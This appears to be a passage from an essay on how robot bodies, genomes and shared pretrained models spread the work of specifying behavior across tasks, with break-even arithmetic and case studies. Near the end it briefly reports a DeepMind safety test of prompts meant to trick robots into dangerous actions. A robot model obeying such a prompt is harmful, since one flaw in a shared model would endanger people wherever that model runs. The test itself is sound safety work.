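Infants also learn to move while their bodies are changing. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, tested whether such change could help a robot. A search program evolved controllers for simulated four- or six-legged robots that had to reach a light 20 meters away. In the main version, each robot began its trial as a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a controller succeeded, the next phase had the legs finish growing two-thirds of the way through the trial, and the phase after that had them finish one-third of the way through. In the last phase, the robot had its full legs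 from the start.

Bongard compared this with four other versions, including one in which the robots always had full legs. He ran 100 searches for each combination of two robots, five versions and five positions of the light, for a total of 5,000. Growing robots with six legs led to a successful adult controller significantly sooner for all five positions of the light. The difference for robots with four legs was significant only for the hardest position. The controllers from growing robots also lost less performance when Bongard applied small random forces to the robots.

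Growth helped only when it was gradual within a robot's life. If each robot kept one body for its whole trial and the legs got longer only between phases, the search took longer than when the body never changed. Each new phase then gave the controllers a body they had never used. Bongard also tried other growth schedules. Those that included both the infant and the adult body in the first phase did better than one that introduced the adult body only in the second.

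The growing body reduced the search but did not shorten the description of the finished robot. The six-legged robot's controller had 624 numbers to evolve with or without growth, and the scoring method was the same. Bongard also had to design the infant body and a schedule of four phases, which added specification. More than one schedule worked, so choosing one probably takes few selection bits. Growth also made the controller more robust without a new reward term.

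The study still took a lot of computing. Each search could use up to 30 hours of processor time, so 5,000 searches could take about 17 years on one processor. Discover's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart* gives a figure of 50 to 100 years for the study. Most of this computing was used to compare the versions, so a designer who already knew which one to use would need far less.

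A search can also change the bodies. Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2018), in *How morphological development can guide evolution*, report that when simulated agents both develop and evolve, evolution finds bodies that tolerate changes in their controllers. Such a body reduces the selection bits for its controller. Nobody has to identify these bodies in advance, but the search must run long enough to find them.

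### What evolution supplies

Infants, like the robot dog, start with some movements and a way of learning from them. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* followed 18 infants from about four days old until they began to walk, at about 14 months, and recorded their leg muscle activity. Newborns had very few basic patterns of muscle coordination but combined them in highly variable ways. In *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* (2018), Fagard, Esseily and colleagues describe development as beginning before birth, with spontaneous movement and an innate ability to notice and remember its consequences. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (2019), consider this ability essential for a robot to learn without supervision.

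These abilities have to fit into a genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and identifying one of them takes about 37 bits. If each neuron connects to 1,000 others, a complete list of connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold.

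The genome therefore can't list every connection. It has to contain rules for growing them, and Zador argues that these rules give animals much of their ability before they learn anything. The arithmetic alone doesn't show how much of that ability is innate. An adult brain's wiring could exceed the genome's capacity because simple rules produced most of it, because experience did, or because many of its details are random and don't matter.

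In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether rules of this kind can hold useful abilities. Their genome was a small artificial network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections between them. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron in a layer, so the small network needs 20 inputs. With 50 hidden units, it has 1,101 adjustable numbers, or about one for every 900 connections it generates.

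Several standard kinds of network could be compressed by several orders of magnitude and then regenerated. The regenerated networks could perform almost as well as the fully trained originals before any further training. The compressed form also made it easier to learn related tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones. An innate ability can therefore have a much shorter description than the network that carries it out.

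Finding a short description of this kind still takes a long search. Shuvaev and colleagues had to train networks on the task to find out which connections the small network should produce. Evolution tested its rules on living animals for hundreds of millions of years, so the result, though short to describe, may have taken more searching than any other design. A roboticist who wants a comparable starting point has to copy it from animals or run a search, and running a search means choosing how to score the candidates, as with evolved bodies and setpoints.

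The genome is small compared with the brain, but its 6 billion bits (750 megabytes) far exceed the about 300 bits needed for the numbers in a stair-climbing humanoid's 22-term reward. Many of the genome's letters can change without any effect, so natural selection must have specified fewer than 6 billion bits, but nobody knows how many fewer. Turning the genome into a body requires no further instructions, because physics and chemistry make cells stick together, divide and exchange chemicals. A robot's designer has to build or simulate an equivalent process.

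## Spreading body and prior design over many tasks

Amortization means spreading the one-time work of creating a design over the many tasks that reuse it. A design that takes far too much work for one task can be worthwhile if a hundred tasks share it. A genome is a shared prior of this kind, since its rules evolved once and an animal uses them for everything it learns. Robot makers hope to do something similar with versatile bodies and pretrained models. Amortization can lower the total work of specifying behavior even if, on any single task, the work has only moved.

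### The break-even point

Suppose that designing a shared body and prior costs F, and that each task then costs m more. Without them, each task costs M. For n tasks the totals are F + nm and nM, so the shared design is cheaper when

n > F/(M − m)

If F is 120 days of work, M is 10 days and m is 4, the shared design breaks even at 120/(10 − 4) = 20 tasks, where both approaches take 200 days. With the shared design, one task takes 124 days instead of 10, and 100 tasks take 520 days instead of 1,000.

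However many tasks there are, the shared design takes at least m/M of the work of separate designs, which is 40% here. The break-even point is very sensitive to m when m is close to M. Reducing m from 4 days to 2 lowers the break-even point only from 20 tasks to 15, but increasing m to 9 raises it to 120, and at 10 the shared design never breaks even.

Real tasks differ, so the savings on the individual tasks have to add up to more than F. Some savings may be negative, for example if engineers have to train an unwanted behavior out of a pretrained model. The shared design also has to last. If the manufacturer discontinues the robot after 15 tasks and the team has to start again, the team never recovers the 120 days.

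Whether a laboratory saves work also depends on who does the design work F. If twenty laboratories with one task each all built their own shared design, each would do more work than it saved, but if one builds it and the others copy it, the group breaks even. A laboratory that downloads a finished model does only the work m, so it saves a lot of work whether or not the total has fallen.

### The same sum in bits

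In terms of description length, the shared design wins when

L(shared) + Σ L(taskᵢ | shared) < Σ L(taskᵢ)

where L(taskᵢ) is the length of a complete design for task i on its own. Suppose each such design takes 1,200 bits, and 1,000 of them are the same for every task, perhaps because they describe how the legs swing. Moving those 1,000 bits into a shared part saves nothing on the first task, which still needs 1,000 + 200 bits. The second task needs only 200 more. After ten tasks the total is 3,000 bits, compared with 12,000 for separate designs.

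For a single task, describing the shared body and prior design along with the task can't be shorter than the shortest description of the task alone, apart from a constant. This follows from the theorem about adding Kolmogorov complexities, because the joint description also describes the task. The conservation claim could therefore hold for each task separately even if sharing a design reduces the total for all of them, since separate designs repeat what they have in common.

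Real shared designs also contain a lot that any one task doesn't need. If the shared part took 10,000 bits to specify and still saved 1,000 bits per task, it would break even only at ten tasks.

This argument doesn't require a body, since a software library saves work in the same way. Spreading design work over many tasks supports the claim that a body reduces the total work of specifying behavior only if bodies, or priors that work across bodies, make m small.

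The coffee-filled gripper is the clearest example of spreading design work over many tasks, because each new object adds almost no work. The Cornell biped is at the other extreme. It only walks forward on level ground, so there are very few tasks to spread the work over.

### One policy for a thousand bodies

Designers can also share a prior across bodies, in which case n counts robots instead of tasks. Open X-Embodiment, a large collaboration, pooled recordings from different kinds of real robots to train one model on all of them. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports that such collections covered on the order of ten real robots or a hundred simulated ones, and examines what happens with a thousand.

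The researchers wrote a program that generated 1,012 simulated robots, of which 348 were humanoids, 332 had four legs and 332 had six. The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg and the range of their joints. They set aside about a fifth of the robots for testing. They trained a separate expert policy for each robot with reinforcement learning, then trained a single network to imitate all the experts. Besides the usual sensor readings, this network receives a description of each joint and its motor, so it can handle a robot with any number of joints.

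The more bodies the network trained on, the better it controlled new ones. Within one class of robot, training on all the bodies instead of 5% of them could double the reward. For robots with four or six legs, the gains leveled off at about 100 bodies, but for humanoids they continued. With only 5% of the bodies, collecting more data from each stopped improving performance almost immediately.

With no further training, the finished network also controlled two real robots that weren't in its training set, Unitree's four-legged Go2 and its humanoid H1. It needed only the file that describes each robot. The Go2 walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and limped steadily when the researchers restricted one of its knees. The H1 walked less well, and only on a flat laboratory floor.

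Getting a new robot walking this way takes a lot of computing time. Training the experts took about 5 days on 160 graphics cards, or 19,200 card-hours, which is about 19 card-hours per robot. Combining them took another week on one larger card. If each new robot would otherwise need its own 19-hour expert, the shared network saves computing time only after roughly 1,000 new robots, assuming it walks as well as an expert would. For four-legged robots alone, 100 training bodies might be enough, which would lower that number to around 100. But the time needed to train each robot separately can also fall. Seo and colleagues' recipe trains a humanoid in 15 minutes on one card, and at that rate 19,200 card-hours would cover about 77,000 separate training runs.

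Each additional robot, however, required almost no human work. All the robots in a class used the same training settings, and the reward needed no tuning for individual robots, so one set of choices served more than 300 bodies. This is strong evidence that design work can be spread over many bodies, though the saving is due more to the common training recipe than to the shared network, since the experts used the recipe too.

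The robots were also more alike than a thousand real products would be. Within each class, the generator kept mass distribution, joint damping and motor type the same. The only task was walking on flat ground at a commanded speed, so the results provide little evidence about sharing a prior across tasks.

### Retuning for each robot

Other researchers have found that a reward doesn't carry over so easily from one robot to another. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the four-legged ANYmal D and two humanoids, Unitree's H1 and Fourier's N1, to copy the movements of people and dogs in real time. They concede that the method needs "a significant degree of reward tuning from platform to platform".

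| Robot | Reward terms | Weights and scales to choose | Largest weight on a tracking term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal D | 11 | 17 | 3 |
| H1 | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| N1 | 18 | 29 | 30 |

All three robots lose 1,000 points for a fall, so the N1's larger tracking weights make accurate copying count for much more, relative to falling, than it does on the ANYmal. Even the two humanoids, which learned from the same kind of human recordings, needed different weights.

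Heyrman and colleagues also had to choose a wavelet, a short wave-shaped function that the network uses to pick out rhythms in the movement. The wavelet that worked best for the humanoid did markedly worse on the four-legged robot, and vice versa. One called db2 was somewhat less accurate than the best wavelet for each robot but did reasonably well on both, so they recommend it as a default and suggest trying a few others for each new robot.

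Once a robot has its reward, however, new motions need almost no further specification. The H1's policy completed more than 99% of its attempts at 1,933 test motions it had never seen. At 8 bits per number, the H1's weights and scales take 208 bits, or about a tenth of a bit per test motion. So m is large for a new robot but tiny for a new motion on the same robot, provided someone has recorded the motion.

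The recordings are a shared prior too, and they suit some bodies better than others. The H1 copied tall people much more accurately than short ones, with an error in body orientation of 0.098 for the tallest tenth of the people recorded and 0.315 for the shortest tenth. Heyrman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting a small person's movements onto a robot of fixed size.

Retuning isn't always this extensive. Seo and colleagues' two humanoids and Kim and colleagues' seven robots needed little, but they only had to follow walking commands. A robot copying a dance step has to balance accuracy against staying upright more exactly, and the right balance seems to depend on the body.

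### General robot models

Companies are building single large models meant to serve many tasks and bodies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, released in November 2026, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company says it can be adapted to any two-armed robot "in just a few hours". It runs on Apollo 2, a humanoid with five-fingered hands, and on a pair of Franka arms with two-fingered grippers.

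Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the most demanding trial. On working production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow and using a pipette. It succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task.

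The factory job still needed more training. The head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, said that the models improved a lot over a few weeks of it. Adapting the model to a body may therefore take hours, while making it good enough for one factory job takes weeks. A second Infobae article, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), reports that robots can now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. If that means 3 weeks of one person's time instead of 26, each task saves 23 weeks. At that rate, a model that took 600 person-years to develop (an invented figure) would break even at about 1,360 tasks. A company that sells to thousands of factories could reach that number much more easily than a single factory could.

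Sharing may also limit how good the robot can get at any one job. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. A factory that can't accept one failure in 25 has to make the remaining improvement itself, which raises m.

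In September 2025, Mezha reported in *Нова модель Gemini Robotics 1.5* that skills learned by a two-armed robot worked on a Franka robot and on Apollo without extra tuning. Ten months later, Parada wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that transferring learned skills between bodies "remains incredibly difficult". Both statements can be true, since a few successful demonstrations don't establish how often transfer fails.

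Many factories have little reason to share design work across tasks. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripts or a human operator. An arm that welds the same seam for ten years has only one task, and scripting that task may well be the cheapest option.

### Language models at the controls

A general language model is an even broader prior, because companies have already paid to develop it for other purposes. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had nine models write code to direct a simulated Unitree G1 through ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

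That is impressive for a model that nobody built to drive this robot, and the human work per task was small. Each model got five practice runs on a task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. But Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, points out that the results were uneven. Astra was perfect at navigating a warehouse and at tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If that means 10 out of 10 on each, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models moved boxes onto a shelf only by pressing them between the robot's palms.

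The saving also depended on another prior, a separate controller that kept the robot balanced. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and that they can't control humanoids without a pretrained policy. The choice of interface between model and robot is also part of F, and it can greatly affect both success and cost. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average cost of $164.34 each. With the same model and better software, it succeeded in all 10, at $12.72 each.

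These running costs don't appear in the break-even formula. At $12.72 per attempt, 1,000 repetitions cost $12,720, which would pay for a fair amount of work on a dedicated program. A shared prior that reduces design work can therefore still cost more overall on a job that repeats often.

For these models, a body can add to the work. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a November 2026 test of 16 complete jobs in places such as cafés and laboratories. In one version, the models controlled grippers that floated freely through the simulated room. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 jobs, and Astra finished 1. In the other version, the models had to control a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary mechanical limits, and none of the nine finished any jobs.

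Advocates of cheap design might not be surprised, because nobody had matched that body to those jobs or to the models. But the result counts against the idea that a body makes things easier in general. The language models' knowledge of how to make a drink was useful with either set of controls, while the arms added problems of reach and posture that somebody would have to solve.

An average over tasks can also hide which tasks benefit from sharing. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks on which an earlier Astra model briefly came first. The Astra model did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but did poorly on precise movements. Specialized robot models showed the opposite pattern. If the benchmark had included a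 few more precision tasks, another model might have come first. A designer should therefore estimate m for the tasks the robot will actually do.

### Whether the body or the data does the saving

Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that robots running on large models are only weakly embodied. On this view, the models send commands to the body but don't exploit its physics as a passive walker does. If so, new tasks take little work to specify mainly because of the data, and the success of these models is poor evidence that embodiment reduces specification.

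Some of the evidence fits this argument. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had devised a set of challenges for humanoids said that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. The extra data replaced a sensor, so part of the specification moved from the body into the recordings. The same roboticist said that teaching a robot a task typically means having a person steer it through the task hundreds of times. At 2 minutes each, 300 demonstrations would take 10 hours of human work for every new task.

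Simulation could reduce these hours. In March 2026 Ai2, a research institute, announced models that worked on real robots after training entirely in simulation, with no manually collected data. The reduction in m would again come from data, and F would rise because someone has to build the simulated rooms and objects first.

With the thousand simulated robots, more data from a few bodies hardly helped, but more bodies helped a lot. The network also used a description of each body to decide how to move it, so the body did matter to what the network learned. But the bodies helped by making the data more varied. The researchers didn't choose legs that would swing well without control, and a robot with awkward legs contributed to the training set like any other.

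A direct test would keep the model and its training data fixed and change only how much the body helps. For example, researchers could give the model either a stiff gripper or a soft one that molds itself to objects, then count how many demonstrations it needs with each to learn 50 new tasks. If it needed half as many with the soft gripper, the body would be reducing m, and the total saving would grow with every further task. The coffee gripper suggests this could happen for picking things up. A soft gripper probably wouldn't help a robot decide which of two similar bottles its owner wants.

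### What each task still has to specify

The goal differs from task to task, and a shared body can't supply it. Someone still has to tell the robot at Mercedes-Benz which brackets go into which car, however well it handles them. If a shared prior leaves 1,000 goals equally likely, specifying the right one takes about 10 bits, and better hands or more training in using them won't reduce that number.

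A prior that includes knowledge of people can reduce the work of specification, since most requests are ordinary. A language model already encodes roughly what a clean kitchen looks like, so the owner only has to mention exceptions, such as a handmade mug that can't go in the dishwasher. To some extent, this part of the specification can be done once and reused across many tasks. But the prior reduces the work least when a person's wishes are unusual, which is also when a confident guess does the most harm.

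Stating the wish isn't always enough, either. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once. In a milder case, Heyrman and colleagues' four-legged robot received the movements of a cantering dog and trotted instead. The canter was missing from its training data. Trotting was safer than copying the canter exactly, which made another version of the policy fall, but a designer who wanted a canter would have to do the extra work of adding it to the training.

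### Errors in the shared part

A mistake in a shared design affects every task that uses it. Suppose any design has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If 100 tasks each have a separate design, about 5 of the designs will be flawed, and there is practically no chance that all of them will be. If the tasks share one design, the expected number affected is still 5, but there is a 95% chance that none are and a 5% chance that all 100 are. A company might repair 5 robots without much trouble, but a flaw in all 100 could shut it down.

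For a safety test, Google DeepMind collected prompts meant to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. With Gemini 4 Argon supervising, the system resisted 98.8% of them according to UA.News, and 99.5% according to Infobae. Both figures are high, but a prompt that gets through could work on many of the robots that run the same model, whether in factories or homes.

Repairs also spread over many tasks. When Fauna Robotics was teaching its robot to walk, the robot could cope with almost every surface but tripped on one very rough carpet, so the team bought a lot of carpets. A better walking policy benefits every task that involves crossing a room, so testing a shared part like this thoroughly can be worth much more than testing any single task. If 20 days of tests would find a flaw that affects 100 tasks, the testing takes a fifth of a day per task.

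The designer still has to do some testing for each task. A gripper that sometimes squeezes too hard can sort steel brackets without damaging them but may break an egg. The designer can check the shared part once against everything it is already supposed to do, but each new use may depend on something nobody has checked, and the work of finding out belongs in m.
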